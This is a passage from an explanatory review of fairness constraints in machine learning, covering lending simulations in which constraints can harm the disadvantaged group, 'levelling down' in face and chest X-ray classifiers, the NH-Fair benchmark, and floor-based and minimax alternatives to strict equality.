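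They trained four types of model: a decision tree, a naive Bayes classifier, logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees. They trained each type without a constraint and then under each of five constraints, using the Fairlearn toolkit. The constraints were demographic parity, equalised odds, equal opportunity, equal false positive rates and error-rate parity, which requires the same share of wrong predictions in each group. As in Liu and colleagues' simulation, a repaid loan added 75 points and a default took away 150.

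The table gives the results for the decision tree, which was 88.2% accurate without a constraint. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Constraint | Gap between groups before | Gap after | Accuracy after | Black applicants' average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 49.40 | 0.45 | 84.7% | Fell the most |
| Equalised odds | 23.77 | 3.77 | 85.4% | Fell |
| Equal opportunity | 23.77 | 1.88 | 86.6% | Fell |
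| Equal false positive rates | 20.44 | 0.34 | 87.4% | Fell |
| Error-rate parity | 4.45 | 1.16 | 85.3% | Rose, about as much as with no constraint |

Every constraint narrowed the fairness gaps between Black and White applicants, but Black applicants' scores rose on average only under the unconstrained model and error-rate parity. Demographic parity was the worst constraint for Black applicants with all four types of model. White applicants' scores rose by similar amounts regardless of the constraint.

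Demographic parity did so badly because a default lowers a borrower's score by twice as much as a repayment raises it. If 34 of every 100 Black applicants would repay, lending to all 34 adds 2,550 points, and 17 defaults cancel that gain. Even a model that could identify every good borrower would lower the group's average score if it approved more than 51% of its members. The decision tree began with an approval gap of 49 points, and closing it hardly changed white applicants' results. The tree must therefore have closed the gap mainly by approving many more Black applicants, almost certainly more than 51% of them.

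Error-rate parity, the only constraint that did not harm Black applicants, seems not to have helped them either. If the unconstrained tree made more mistakes about Black applicants than about white ones, the published accuracy and gap imply error rates of about 15.7% for Black applicants and 11.3% for white applicants. Under the constraint, the same calculation gives 15.7% and 14.6%. On these figures, the constraint narrowed the gap only by adding mistakes about white applicants.

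### Other score changes and other populations

Jorgensen and colleagues also varied how much repayment or default changes a borrower's credit score, drawing each change at random around a chosen average. When repayment added about 100 points and default subtracted about 100, only demographic parity lowered Black applicants' average score. Equalised odds, equal opportunity and equal false positive rates raised it, but by less than the unconstrained tree did.

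When repayment added about 150 points and default subtracted about 75, the constraints differed less, but demographic parity was still the worst. A loan with these effects helps anyone with more than a one-third chance of repaying. The borrowers approved only under demographic parity must therefore have repaid less than a third of the time on average.

Finally, they created eight more datasets by varying the Black share of applicants (12%, 50% or 88%) and the share of Black applicants who would repay (34%, 50% or 66%). As the Black share of applicants rose, the results for Black applicants under the constraints improved, and when they were in the majority the results were close to those of the unconstrained model. This fits Liu and colleagues' proof that a small group is the most exposed to over-lending.

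Raising the repayment rate in the training data also helped, but only when the model was tested on people who repaid more often. Rebalancing the training data does not change how many real borrowers will repay, and when Jorgensen and colleagues tested the same models on the original population, Black applicants' results changed little.

### Assumptions behind the harm

Jorgensen and colleagues trained their models for accuracy, which makes harm more likely. A model that counts both kinds of mistake equally approves anyone with a better than 50% chance of repaying. But if repaying raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, the borrower needs a better than 67% chance of repaying to expect a gain. The unconstrained model therefore already approves some people whom a loan would be expected to hurt. Any further applicants approved under a fairness constraint are more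 likely to default than repay, so if the model estimates those chances well, extra approvals can only lower the group's average score.

The same is true when repayment and default have equal effects, because the borrower's break-even point is then also 50%. The bank in Liu and colleagues' study starts from a threshold of 80% or more, so it can still make more loans that help borrowers. Jorgensen and colleagues' finding that most constraints hurt Black applicants is therefore weak evidence about lenders that set their thresholds by profit.

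Both studies also treat refusal as harmless. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a refusal can slightly lower a credit score and show how to add this to their model. Jorgensen and colleagues leave out refused applicants because banks rarely track what happens to them. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, instead run lending simulations in which a refusal lowers an applicant's credit score by 50 points. A loan is then better for the applicant's expected score than a refusal if $225p - 150$ is above −50, which requires only a 44% chance of repaying.

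| Points gained by repaying | Points lost by defaulting | Chance of repaying needed if refusal costs nothing | Chance needed if refusal costs 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 150 | 67% | 44% |
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 25% |
| 150 | 75 | 33% | 11% |

The 100 extra borrowers, who repay 60% of the time, would still lose an average of 15 points each with loans, but they would lose 50 without them. In the outcome-curve example, an 80% approval rate would leave the disadvantaged group with an average loss of about 11 points, compared with about 30 under the unconstrained rule. Demographic parity would still cause active harm, because scores would fall, but they would fall much less than with no constraint. The 50-point loss from refusal is an assumption, as are the 75-point gain from repayment and the 150-point loss from default.

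The repayment data record whether people fell behind on any account, but a lender needs to know whether an applicant would repay a particular new loan. Someone who has missed a credit card payment might still repay a car loan, and a new loan might cause missed payments on other accounts. The sample also covers consumers with credit scores, who may differ from the people who apply for a given loan.

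A credit score is also not the same as welfare. A borrower might default on a loan that paid for urgent medical treatment and still be glad they took it, while another might repay only by going without food. In these models, applicants get either a standard loan or none, whereas a real bank could offer a risky applicant a smaller one. The studies show that too much extra lending can harm borrowers, but the point at which the harm begins depends on numbers that the researchers chose.

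### When a fairer lender also loses less

Valdrighi and colleagues ask whether a lender could also gain from being fairer once its loans have changed the borrowers. Their lender chooses a policy by minimising

$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{lender's loss} + \lambda\times\text{unfairness},$$

where $\lambda$ is a fairness weight between 0 and 1. The policy looks like the best available compromise on past data. Loans and refusals then change people's scores, and the lender applies the same policy to the changed population.

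The argument starts with an applicant exactly at the lender's break-even point. If a default costs five times the profit on a repaid loan, that point is an 83.3% chance of repaying. Lending to this person costs the lender nothing on average. A borrower who repays comes back with a higher score and is now a profitable customer, and one who defaults falls below the threshold and can be refused next time. The lender has gained a chance of a better customer for free. Valdrighi and colleagues show that this chance is worth

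$$c_{FP}\,(\alpha^{+}-\bar{c}),$$

where $c_{FP}$ is the loss from a default, $\bar{c}$ is the break-even chance and $\alpha^{+}$ is the borrower's chance of repaying again after a first repaid loan. If that chance rises from 83.3% to 93.3%, the gain is $5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$, or half the profit on a good loan.

Lending to people slightly below the break-even point can therefore reduce the lender's later losses. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, a lender that gives fairness little or no weight could improve profit or fairness without worsening the other by giving fairness more weight. The proof applies when fairness means improving the position of the worse-off group, which they call Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls. A lender pursuing this goal never approves fewer people in either group.

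If fairness means closing the gap between groups, as in demographic parity, the lender may also turn away good customers from the advantaged group. The result then holds only if the gain from the disadvantaged group exceeds this loss and the disadvantaged group does not overtake the advantaged one.

A simulation of 500,000 applicants, based on the 2003 data, tested the theory. Applicants lost 150 points if they defaulted and 50 if they were refused. At the start, the lender's best thresholds were a score of about 655 for Black applicants and 600 for white applicants. Under the Rawlsian goal, some low fairness weights were worse for both sides than a higher one.

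| Points gained by repaying | Fairness weights that a higher weight beat | Black applicants' threshold at the higher weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | Below about 0.09 | About 620 |
| 75 | Below about 0.19 | About 580 |
| 150 | Below about 0.27 | About 550 |

The threshold for white applicants stayed the same in all three cases. When Valdrighi and colleagues switched to closing the gap, with 75 points for repayment, that threshold rose towards 700. Because most applicants were white, the lender lost more by turning some of them away than it gained by lending to more Black applicants. It did best with no weight on fairness, and only levelling up benefited both sides.

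These results conflict less with Liu and colleagues' than they first appear to. In their simulations, Valdrighi and colleagues measure how borrowers fare by the share of applicants refused, so a default counts against a policy only if it leads to a later refusal. A policy could do well by this measure while lowering borrowers' scores. They recognise this problem and calculate when lending also raises an applicant's expected score. If repayment adds 75 points and default subtracts 150, the chance of repayment must again be above two-thirds. Both papers imply that when a lender breaks even at an 83% chance of repayment, modest extra lending to people with a 67% to 83% chance can help borrowers.

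The lender's gain is less certain because the comparison includes the lender's losses only after scores have changed, which leaves out defaults in the first round of extra loans. Those defaults cost the lender almost nothing when the threshold is near the break-even point, but they cost more as the threshold falls.

A lender's own results can be misleading. In another simulation, Valdrighi and colleagues assumed that scores could never rise and that each default lowered them by 150 points. As the fairness weight increased from zero, Black applicants became less likely to repay, yet a lender that measured its performance by accuracy appeared to improve because borrowers whom the extra loans had pushed into default were now easy to classify as bad risks. The improvement disappeared when the lender counted only the profits and losses on loans it had made.

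### Opposite effects over many rounds

The studies by Liu and colleagues and by Valdrighi and colleagues follow borrowers through one change in their scores. In *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020) model decisions that repeat until the share of qualified people in each group stabilizes. They define the disadvantaged group as the one with the lower share of qualified people at that point.

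Approval can affect people in two ways in their model. It may give them a "leg-up", by providing money or experience that makes them more likely to be qualified next time. Or it may cause a "lack of motivation", because people who have already been approved feel less need to improve. Suppose the leg-up is stronger and each round works as follows:

| Starting position | Chance of being qualified next round if refused | Chance if approved |
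|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | 10% | 30% |
| Qualified | 70% | 90% |

If the bank always approves 60% of a group's qualified members and 10% of its unqualified ones, the qualified share settles at 40%. If a constraint raises those approval rates to 80% and 30%, the share settles at 53%. If the two columns of chances are swapped, so that approval weakens motivation, the same change in approval rates lowers the qualified share from 56% to 48%.

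Zhang and colleagues study the case where equally qualified people have the same scores in both groups, but the groups respond differently to decisions. They prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity then narrow the long-run gap between the groups if the leg-up effect is stronger, and widen it if the lack-of-motivation effect is stronger. The disadvantaged group stays behind in both cases.

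The effects are harder to predict when the groups' scores differ. Zhang and colleagues study a case where unqualified people in one group tend to score lower than unqualified people in the other, and where approval makes people more likely to be qualified later. Under some further conditions on the bank's costs, equal opportunity always narrows the gap in qualification rates. Demographic parity may also narrow it, or may cause the group that was ahead to fall behind. They also show that two groups that would have become equally qualified without a constraint can end up unequal with one.

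The gap can widen without the disadvantaged group becoming less qualified, since the other group may have gained more. They also found that when the leg-up is stronger than the lack of motivation, approving more people than under the most profitable fair policy raises the qualified share in both groups. When the lack of motivation is stronger, approving fewer people raises it. Directly helping people become or stay qualified, for instance through training, raises the share in either case.

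Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations on the 2003 credit scores, assuming that the leg-up effect was stronger. Demographic parity generally brought Black and white repayment rates closer together than equal opportunity did, reversing the ranking in Liu and colleagues' simulation. But this result depended on how the researchers assumed people would respond to loans. When they assumed that Black borrowers were less likely than white ones to become or remain qualified after the same decision, the gap in repayment rates grew. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) reports another simulation of repeated lending, in which a fairness constraint narrowed the gap in approvals, but the disadvantaged group's credit scores barely improved with or without it.

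### The borrower data that would decide the question

To know whether extra approvals help, a researcher needs to compare what happens to similar applicants with and without a loan. Ordinary bank records show outcomes only for applicants who were approved, a problem that *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses. Without outcomes for refused applicants, nobody can tell whether a borrower whose score fell by 15 points would have lost nothing if refused, as Liu and colleagues assume, or 50 points, as Valdrighi and colleagues assume.

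A lender could test most directly whether more approvals help borrowers by approving a random half of the applicants it would normally refuse and following both halves for several years. The approved half would show how often such applicants repay, and comparing the halves would show how the loans affected their credit scores, debts and incomes. The researchers would also need to record whether refused applicants borrowed elsewhere, and at what price, since the alternative to a bank loan may be a more expensive loan.

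Random lending may expose people to harm, and Valdrighi and colleagues note a similar ethical concern about deciding bail by coin flip. A safer method is to compare people just above an existing threshold with people just below it. This would work for a constraint that moves the threshold slightly, but demographic parity can move it a long way. In Jorgensen and colleagues' data, it had to close a gap of 49 points. The comparison provides no information about the applicants furthest below the old threshold, who are the most likely to default.

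A study would have to report results separately for each group, because people from different groups with the same score may repay at different rates or respond differently to a loan. It would also have to cover more than one loan per person, because a single repayment doesn't show whether the first loan helped the borrower qualify for a second or whether they would have qualified anyway.

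## Whether methods raise the worse-off group or lower everyone

An approved loan can hurt the borrower, so lending studies have to model what happens after the decision. In image recognition and medical diagnosis, a correct prediction usually helps the person it concerns, so researchers can run a fairness method on real images and compare each group's results before and after. They need both groups' figures because the gap alone does not show which group's results changed.

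### Seven methods on photographs of faces

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, tested seven existing methods on CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs. They trained neural networks to recognise 13 attributes, such as glasses, a fringe or a smile. The two groups were people annotators marked as male and everyone else. For each attribute, the worse-off group was the one with the lower rate. The table gives percentages averaged over the 13 attributes. The starting figures differ because the methods build on different networks.

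| Method | True positive rate, better-off group | True positive rate, worse-off group | Gap | Accuracy, worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting the training images | 72.3 → 67.4 | 57.1 → 59.7 | 15.2 → 7.7 | 89.5 → 89.1 |
| Domain-discriminative training | 72.3 → 70.1 | 57.1 → 55.1 | 15.2 → 15.1 | 89.5 → 89.4 |
| Domain-independent training | 72.3 → 75.6 | 57.1 → 66.0 | 15.2 → 9.6 | 89.5 → 88.9 |
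| Adversarial training | 72.3 → 59.6 | 57.1 → 40.7 | 15.2 → 18.9 | 89.5 → 88.1 |
| Adding synthetic images | 73.9 → 70.4 | 61.3 → 61.2 | 12.5 → 9.1 | 90.1 → 89.8 |
| Penalty on the gap | 73.9 → 56.1 | 61.3 → 52.3 | 12.5 → 3.8 | 90.1 → 87.9 |
| FairMixup | 80.9 → 47.8 | 72.9 → 44.3 | 8.0 → 3.6 | 91.4 → 86.4 |

The worse-off group lost accuracy under all seven methods. Its true positive rate fell under five of them, and so did the better-off group's. The two methods that came closest to equality reduced the worse-off group's accuracy the most. With either the gap penalty or FairMixup, the better-off group ended with a lower true positive rate than the worse-off group had at the start.

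Reweighting raised the worse-off group's true positive rate and lowered the other group's, as people usually expect of a fairness method. Domain-independent training raised the rate in both groups, but accuracy fell in both, so the network must have made more false positives.

### Why training data can hide the gap

A large neural network can learn its training images almost perfectly. Its true positive rate on those images is then close to 100% in every group, so equal opportunity already holds there. An engineer who enforces it on the training images has nothing to correct, because the gap between groups appears only on new images.

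Zietlow and colleagues express this by splitting each group's expected error into three parts. Noise, $N$, comes from inconsistent labels. Bias, $B$, is error that remains because the model is too simple for the pattern. Variance, $V$, comes from learning on a limited sample. The gap between groups $A$ and $B$ is

$$|(N_A+B_A+V_A)-(N_B+B_B+V_B)|.$$

A small model trained on census records has substantial noise and bias, and both show up in the training data, so a constraint enforced on that data can also work on new people. For a large image network, noise and bias on the training set are close to zero. The gap is then roughly $|V_A-V_B|$, which an engineer can measure only on images held out of training. Most existing methods don't use held-out images to measure the groups' error rates.

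Gaps can still narrow, because random guessing also satisfies equal opportunity. Suppose the true positive rates on new images are 74% and 61%, and the training procedure has the same effect as replacing half of the network's decisions with coin flips. The rates fall to 62% and 55.5%, which halves the gap but leaves both groups worse off. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that some methods work roughly this way, by disturbing the training process or adding unsuitable synthetic images.

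The argument applies only to fairness criteria that a perfect classifier satisfies. If the attribute is more common in one group, a perfect classifier violates demographic parity, so enforcing parity on the training images would still have an effect.

Their own remedy was to generate varied new training images for whichever group needed them, judging need by accuracy on held-out data. With two groups, this slightly raised the worse-off group's accuracy, the measure the method targeted, from 90.1% to 90.4%. But that group's true positive rate fell from 61.3% to 59.8%, and the gap in true positive rates widened.

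Splitting each group into people with and without the attribute, which made four groups, gave better results. Accuracy in the weakest of the four rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, and the gap in true positive rates between the sexes fell from 22 points to 12. Overall accuracy dropped by 1.6 points. Generating images without targeting the weakest group barely helped that group.

### Chest X-rays and new hospitals

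Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, trained networks to predict whether an X-ray shows no disease, so a false positive means telling a sick patient that nothing is wrong. Three of the methods they tested add a penalty for violating equalised odds. They increased the weight of this penalty in steps and recorded the results for each ethnic group.

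At high weights the penalty closed the gaps between groups, but it did not improve predictions for any group at any weight. Whenever a group's true positive rate rose, its false positive rate rose too. Once the networks satisfied equalised odds, they were much worse than before at telling sick patients from healthy ones in every group. The starting network was trained on equal numbers of images from each group. None of the other methods, including those designed to help the worst-off group, did significantly better than this network for that group.

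The labels may have contributed to the gaps. Software had produced them from radiologists' written reports. When a radiologist checked 1,200 reports that the software had marked as showing no disease, only 64% of the labels were correct. Labels were least accurate for patients over 80, for whom the networks performed worst. Equal error rates on these labels would not guarantee equal rates of missed disease.

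Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) initially reached a more favourable result in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*. The figures here come from that preprint, which *Nature Medicine* published the next year as *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. The researchers trained 3,456 networks on X-rays from a Boston hospital, covering four diagnostic tasks and groups defined by age, race, sex, and race and sex together. When an ordinary network looked for an enlarged heart, the rate at which it missed the condition differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and patients over 80. Some fairness methods closed this gap while keeping a similar AUC, which is the chance that the network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. The AUC of the worst-off group also stayed similar.

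The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Equalised odds constrains two error rates, while Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured the gap in only one. A network can close a gap in missed disease by flagging more patients in one group and fewer in another, without changing how well it ranks patients within either group. A stable AUC therefore does not show whether the gap closed because the network misses fewer cases in the worse-off group or because it misses more in the other. Some other measures did get worse. When the task was to predict no disease, networks with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps between groups in the accuracy of their risk estimates.

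The gains often did not carry over to other hospitals. Yang, Zhang and colleagues checked, for 16 combinations of task and group, whether the networks that were fairest on the Boston data were also fairest on outside data. The relationship between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was negative in five combinations and weak in three more.

One network, trained on Stanford X-rays to identify patients with no disease, wrongly cleared sick women and sick men there at almost the same rate. On the Boston X-rays, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, so both groups were worse off and a gap had reopened. Networks that had picked up less information about patients' demographics often stayed fairer at new hospitals.

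### The NH-Fair benchmark

A fairness method can look good simply because the researchers compared it with a badly trained model. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, address this with a benchmark, NH-Fair, short for "fairness without harm". They used more than 10,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics chips to tune the ordinary models as carefully as the fairness methods.

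Their no-harm criterion adds a floor for each group to the usual goal of a small gap. Let $R_a(h)$ be the average loss of model $h$ on group $a$, and let $h_0$ be the best ordinary model. A fairness method passes if

$$R_a(h)\le R_a(h_0)\quad\text{for every group } a.$$

The model $h_0$ is the one that comes closest to matching, for all groups at once, the best result that any ordinary model achieves for each group.

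The benchmark has seven datasets:

- **Faces and people:** CelebA (wavy hair, compared by sex), UTKFace (sex, compared by race), FairFace (ethnicity, compared by sex) and Facet (whether the face is visible, compared by sex).
- **Skin lesions:** HAM10000 (malignancy, compared by age) and Fitz17k (malignancy, compared by skin tone).
- **Birds:** Waterbirds (land or water species, compared by the background of the picture).

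Tan and colleagues include the bird images because earlier fairness papers used them, but they warn that a simple mismatch between bird and background is easier to fix than differences between groups of people.

They tested 13 methods. One cannot handle FairFace's several categories, which leaves 90 combinations of method and dataset. The table tallies the outcomes for the two groups on test images, measured by AUC for skin lesions and accuracy for the other datasets.

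| Result compared with the best ordinary model | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Both groups better off | 29 |
| Weaker group better off, stronger group worse off | 9 |
| Both groups worse off | 39 |
| Weaker group worse off, stronger group better off | 13 |

The weaker group did worse in 52 of the 90 combinations, although many of the changes were under a percentage point. The least common result was a gain for the weaker group and a loss for the stronger one, which people often assume fairness requires.

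RandAugment had the best record, although it wasn't designed for fairness. It distorts the training images at random, for example by rotating them, to make them more varied. It left no group worse off on any dataset but narrowed the gap between groups on only two. Among the methods designed for fairness, FSCL did best. It trains the network to represent people with the same label similarly, whichever group they belong to. The table gives the weaker group's result, then the stronger group's, in per cent.

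| Dataset | Ordinary model | RandAugment | FSCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 83.8 / 90.5 | 83.9 / 90.7 | 82.6 / 89.9 |
| UTKFace | 91.8 / 94.0 | 92.2 / 94.5 | 92.6 / 94.7 |
| FairFace | 66.3 / 67.2 | 67.7 / 69.1 | 64.6 / 66.3 |
| Facet | 64.2 / 68.6 | 64.9 / 68.7 | 65.0 / 68.6 |
| HAM10000 | 84.7 / 88.8 | 84.7 / 89.7 | 85.9 / 89.6 |
| Fitz17k | 88.4 / 91.3 | 90.2 / 92.7 | 89.8 / 92.0 |

FSCL narrowed the gap without lowering either group's result on UTKFace, Facet, HAM10000 and Fitz17k. No other method did this on more than two of the six datasets of people. FSCL made both groups worse off on CelebA and FairFace.

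GapReg, which directly penalises the accuracy gap between groups and so comes closest to a fairness constraint, never left both groups better off. It made both worse off on five datasets, and on two it raised the weaker group's accuracy while lowering the stronger group's. On HAM10000 it cut the gap from 4.1 points to 3.1, but the weaker group's accuracy fell from 84.7 to 82.6 and the stronger group's from 88.8 to 85.6.

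The results also show why methods must be tested on data that wasn't used to choose their settings. Tan and colleagues chose each method's settings on one set of held-out images and tested the method on another. DFR, which retrains only the last layer of a network, seemed to benefit both groups on all seven datasets when judged on the first set, but on only two when judged on the second.

Finally, the benchmark tests large vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. They were trained on far more data, but not on these particular tasks. On the five datasets without skin lesions, Llama 4 Scout was the most accurate of them, averaging 78.7% with a gap of 5.1 points between groups. Qwen2.5-VL, with 72 billion parameters, was almost as accurate and had a gap of 3.4 points. The small, well-tuned ordinary models averaged 79.9%, also with a gap of 3.4 points. Newer vision-language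 models now exist.

Larger versions were usually more accurate but not reliably more equal. As LLaVA grew from 7 to 34 billion parameters, its average gap rose from 3.9 to 7.3 points, but accuracy for the weaker group also rose slightly, from 66.1% to 66.9%. Someone who measured only the gap would have counted this as harm to the weaker group.

### Stacking interventions on tabular data

Simple models should not have the problem of perfectly learned training data. In *Cascaded Debiasing*, Ghai, Mishra and Mueller (2022) used logistic regression on four standard datasets, including Adult and German Credit. They tried nine interventions that act before, during or after training, alone and in 50 combinations of two or three.

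The disadvantaged groups received more favourable decisions. Their average selection rate rose from 34% with no intervention to 44% with three. But predictions became worse for everyone, especially the disadvantaged groups. The F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, fell from 69% to 61% for the advantaged groups and from 63% to 49% for the disadvantaged ones. For a loan applicant, that might mean a better chance of approval but also a higher risk of getting a loan they can't repay.

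On the Adult data, 13 of the interventions narrowed the gap between men's and women's false negative rates, which are the shares of high earners whom the model wrongly classifies as low earners. Only three lowered the rate for both groups. Another five lowered it for women and raised it for men. The remaining five narrowed the gap without lowering the rate for women, the group with the lower selection rate.

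Ghai and colleagues ran every method with its default settings. Cruz and Hardt's careful comparison suggests that better tuning would have avoided some of this damage. The study by Ghai and colleagues is therefore better evidence of what happens when a developer uses a toolkit's defaults than of how much damage equality makes unavoidable.

### Floors in place of equality

Under the minimum rate constraints that Mittelstadt and colleagues propose, the developer chooses the most accurate model for which

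$$r_g(h)\ge m\quad\text{for every group } g,$$

where $r_g$ is a rate such as the true positive rate and $m$ is the floor. If each group has its own threshold, the developer has no reason to lower a group that is already above the floor, because that would reduce accuracy without helping to meet the constraint.

Their first worked example is the Adult data experiment mentioned earlier, in which a floor raised women's selection rate to match men's without lowering men's. They tried many pairs of thresholds, one for men and one for women, and kept the most accurate ones for each level of the floor. Once the two rates were equal, raising the floor further increased both.

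They also tried a lower floor, which raised women's selection rate only to the level it would reach under demographic parity. Men's selection rate and accuracy did not change, and overall accuracy was higher than under parity, but a gap between men and women remained. In the second example, a floor on the true negative rate (the share of unqualified people refused) raised the rate of the group that was behind until the two groups were nearly equal.

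Mittelstadt and colleagues ran these examples on the training data because results on new data would have been noisier and harder to read. The pattern probably holds for new people, since there were only two thresholds to choose and tens of thousands of records. But Zietlow and colleagues criticise this same weakness, the failure to test on new data, and Chris Russell co-wrote both papers.

A floor also has to apply to the right rate. In the earlier example of a lender with two groups of 100, a 70% floor on the selection rate would mean 70 approvals in each group and 20 defaults in the first. An 86% floor on the true positive rate would raise the first group's approvals only from 40 to 43, and all three extra borrowers would repay.

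Another option is to make the worst-off group's error as small as possible, an approach called minimax fairness. Suppose a hospital with two equally large groups of patients can choose between three models:

| Model | Error in the weaker group | Error in the stronger group |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 5% |
| B | 15% | 12% |
| C | 15% | 15% |

A is the most accurate overall, and only C satisfies equality. B and C tie under minimax fairness because the weaker group does equally well under both. *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, by Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), also requires that no group could do better without another doing worse, which rules out C. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues point out that anyone with a minimax model who still wants equality can get it by making the model worse for the stronger group. Going from an equal model to a minimax one is much harder.

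Minimax fairness can justify a large loss for the stronger group in return for a small gain for the weaker one. By this standard, errors of 19% and 19% are better than model A's 20% and 5%. Methods that try to minimise the worst group's error don't always succeed. GroupDRO, a common method that gives more weight in training to whichever group has the larger loss, made both groups worse off on five of NH-Fair's seven datasets.

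Combining equality with a floor for each group avoids that demand. If the floor is each group's result under the unconstrained model, as in NH-Fair, a hospital starting from A must reject both B and C. Full equality would then require a 5% error rate in both groups, which may be impossible if, for example, older patients' other illnesses make their X-rays harder to read. A more realistic rule is to choose the model with the smallest gap among those that meet the floors. Finding one that improves on A will usually take better data or training, because if the hospital could have lowered the weaker group's error without raising the other group's, an ordinary search for accuracy would probably have found such a model.

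A minimum true positive rate is easier to meet, since the hospital can always flag more patients. Doing so causes more false alarms, and Zietlow and colleagues note that a model can achieve a perfect true positive rate by flagging everyone.

### When places are limited

Flagging more patients helps only if the hospital can test or treat them. In the earlier cancer-screening example, the system flags 60 of the 100 Black patients and 80 of the 100 white patients who will develop the disease. If the hospital can't offer any more scans, and detecting one more cancer takes the same number of scans in either group, the best equal result is 70 in each group.

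Mittelstadt and colleagues criticised this outcome as levelling down. They are right if scans are unlimited, but if the number is fixed, detecting ten more cases among Black patients means missing ten more among white patients.

Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) prove in *Resource-Constrained Fairness* that levelling up as far as possible and requiring equality lead to the same decisions when an institution has a fixed number of places. They assume that more places always mean less harm to a group. To reduce the harm to the worst-off group as far as possible, the institution should use every place, since it could give any spare one to that group, whereas levelling down would mean leaving places empty. If another group is still better off, moving a place from that group to the worst-off one reduces the greatest harm. The institution can keep doing this until the groups are equal.

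The number of extra places needed to level up depends on the criterion. For demographic parity there is a limit. If the disadvantaged group is a share $g$ of the population and the overall selection rate is $r$, raising the group to the others' rate takes at most

$$\frac{g\,r}{1-g}$$

of the population in extra places. For a group that makes up 20% of the population and a selection rate of 10%, that is 2.5%, or a quarter more places than before. Equal opportunity has no such guarantee. If the model ranks the group's qualified members last, the institution might have to select the whole group to reach them. Equal precision may be impossible even then, because selecting everyone gives a precision equal to the share of the group that is qualified.

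When the number of places stays fixed, equality can still reduce precision only slightly. Goethals and colleagues measured this loss on six datasets and averaged it over every possible number of places. Equal opportunity lowered precision by at most 1.4 percentage points, and demographic parity by between 0.1 and 6.9. Rodolfa and colleagues found almost no loss in public programmes with few places, but Goethals and colleagues agree only in part. In their tests, the loss was negligible at low selection rates only if the model was good and far more people were qualified than the programme could take.

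### Whether the target or the training is at fault

The two explanations tend to predict harm to different groups. If an engineer enforces equality accurately, using each group's rates on held-out data, the most accurate solution raises the weaker group and lowers the stronger one. When places are not limited, the stronger group's loss is unnecessary, and the equality target causes it. That target doesn't explain the weaker group's losses on CelebA and the chest X-rays, for which the most likely cause in large networks is poor training. The best results in NH-Fair came from more varied training images and better representations, without an equality constraint.

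The target of a small gap still contributes to the worse-off group's losses, because a method can meet it by making that group worse off. A developer who chose among the seven CelebA methods by smallest final gap would pick FairMixup, even though it cut the worse-off group's true positive rate from 73% to 44%. Requiring methods to keep that rate at or above its original level would have ruled out FairMixup.

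These studies can't show how much each fault contributes, because the methods that penalise a gap mostly do so on training data. Separating the two faults would take an experiment that varies the target and the data independently. Researchers would retrain one well-tuned network in four ways, enforcing either equal true positive rates or a minimum rate, and measuring those rates on either the training images or held-out ones. They would then test all four versions on new images, some from another hospital, and check whether any group did worse without another doing better.

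| Where the fault lies | Equality, training images | Equality, held-out images | Floor, training images | Floor, held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | Needless loss | No needless loss | Needless loss | No needless loss |
| Equality target only | Needless loss | Needless loss | No needless loss | No needless loss |
| Either is enough to cause harm | Needless loss | Needless loss | Needless loss | No needless loss |

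The researchers would have to let the number of flagged patients vary, because a floor and an equality rule can lead to the same decisions when that number is fixed. They would also have to report false alarms in each group, because otherwise a network that flagged everyone would pass.

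## What changes when the decision rule cannot use group membership

A decision maker can set separate thresholds for each group only if it knows people's groups and may use that information. Lenders and employers often may not use it, and some organisations never collect it. Yang and colleagues prove that when such decision makers use a group-blind rule to enforce equality, the disadvantaged group can lose approvals in a way that cannot happen under a group-aware rule.

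The proofs assume that an institution knows exactly how likely each kind of person is to be qualified and chooses the best rule given that knowledge. The harm therefore cannot be explained by poor training or a small dataset.

### Group-aware rules

Let $\eta$ be a person's chance of being qualified, given everything the rule may use. With no constraint, the institution approves anyone whose $\eta$ is above a threshold $c$, which is 0.5 if it minds both kinds of mistake equally. Let group 1 be the advantaged group, the one with the higher value of whichever rate the constraint equalises. The best group-aware rule raises the threshold for group 1 and lowers it for group 0 by these amounts:

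| Constraint | Added to group 1's threshold | Subtracted from group 0's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | $\lambda / P(A=1)$ | $\lambda / P(A=0)$ |
| Equal opportunity | $\lambda\,\eta / P(A=1, Y=1)$ | $\lambda\,\eta / P(A=0, Y=1)$ |
| Equal false positive rates | $\lambda\,(1-\eta) / P(A=1, Y=0)$ | $\lambda\,(1-\eta) / P(A=0, Y=0)$ |

The number $\lambda$ is zero if the unconstrained rule already satisfies the constraint. Otherwise it is just large enough to bring the gap within the tolerance.

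A lower threshold keeps everyone in the disadvantaged group who was already approved and adds others, so the group's equalised rate never falls, whatever the distribution of the data. A stricter tolerance never reduces the group's gain. But the people added are less likely to be qualified than those approved before, so the group's precision falls or stays the same. This is how demographic parity led to over-lending in the credit-score simulations. The advantaged group's equalised rate falls or stays the same, and its precision rises or stays the same.

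The guarantee covers only the rate that the constraint equalises. In the example where equal opportunity led to too little lending, the group with the lower selection rate had the higher true positive rate. Yang and colleagues would call that group advantaged, so its loss is consistent with their theorem.

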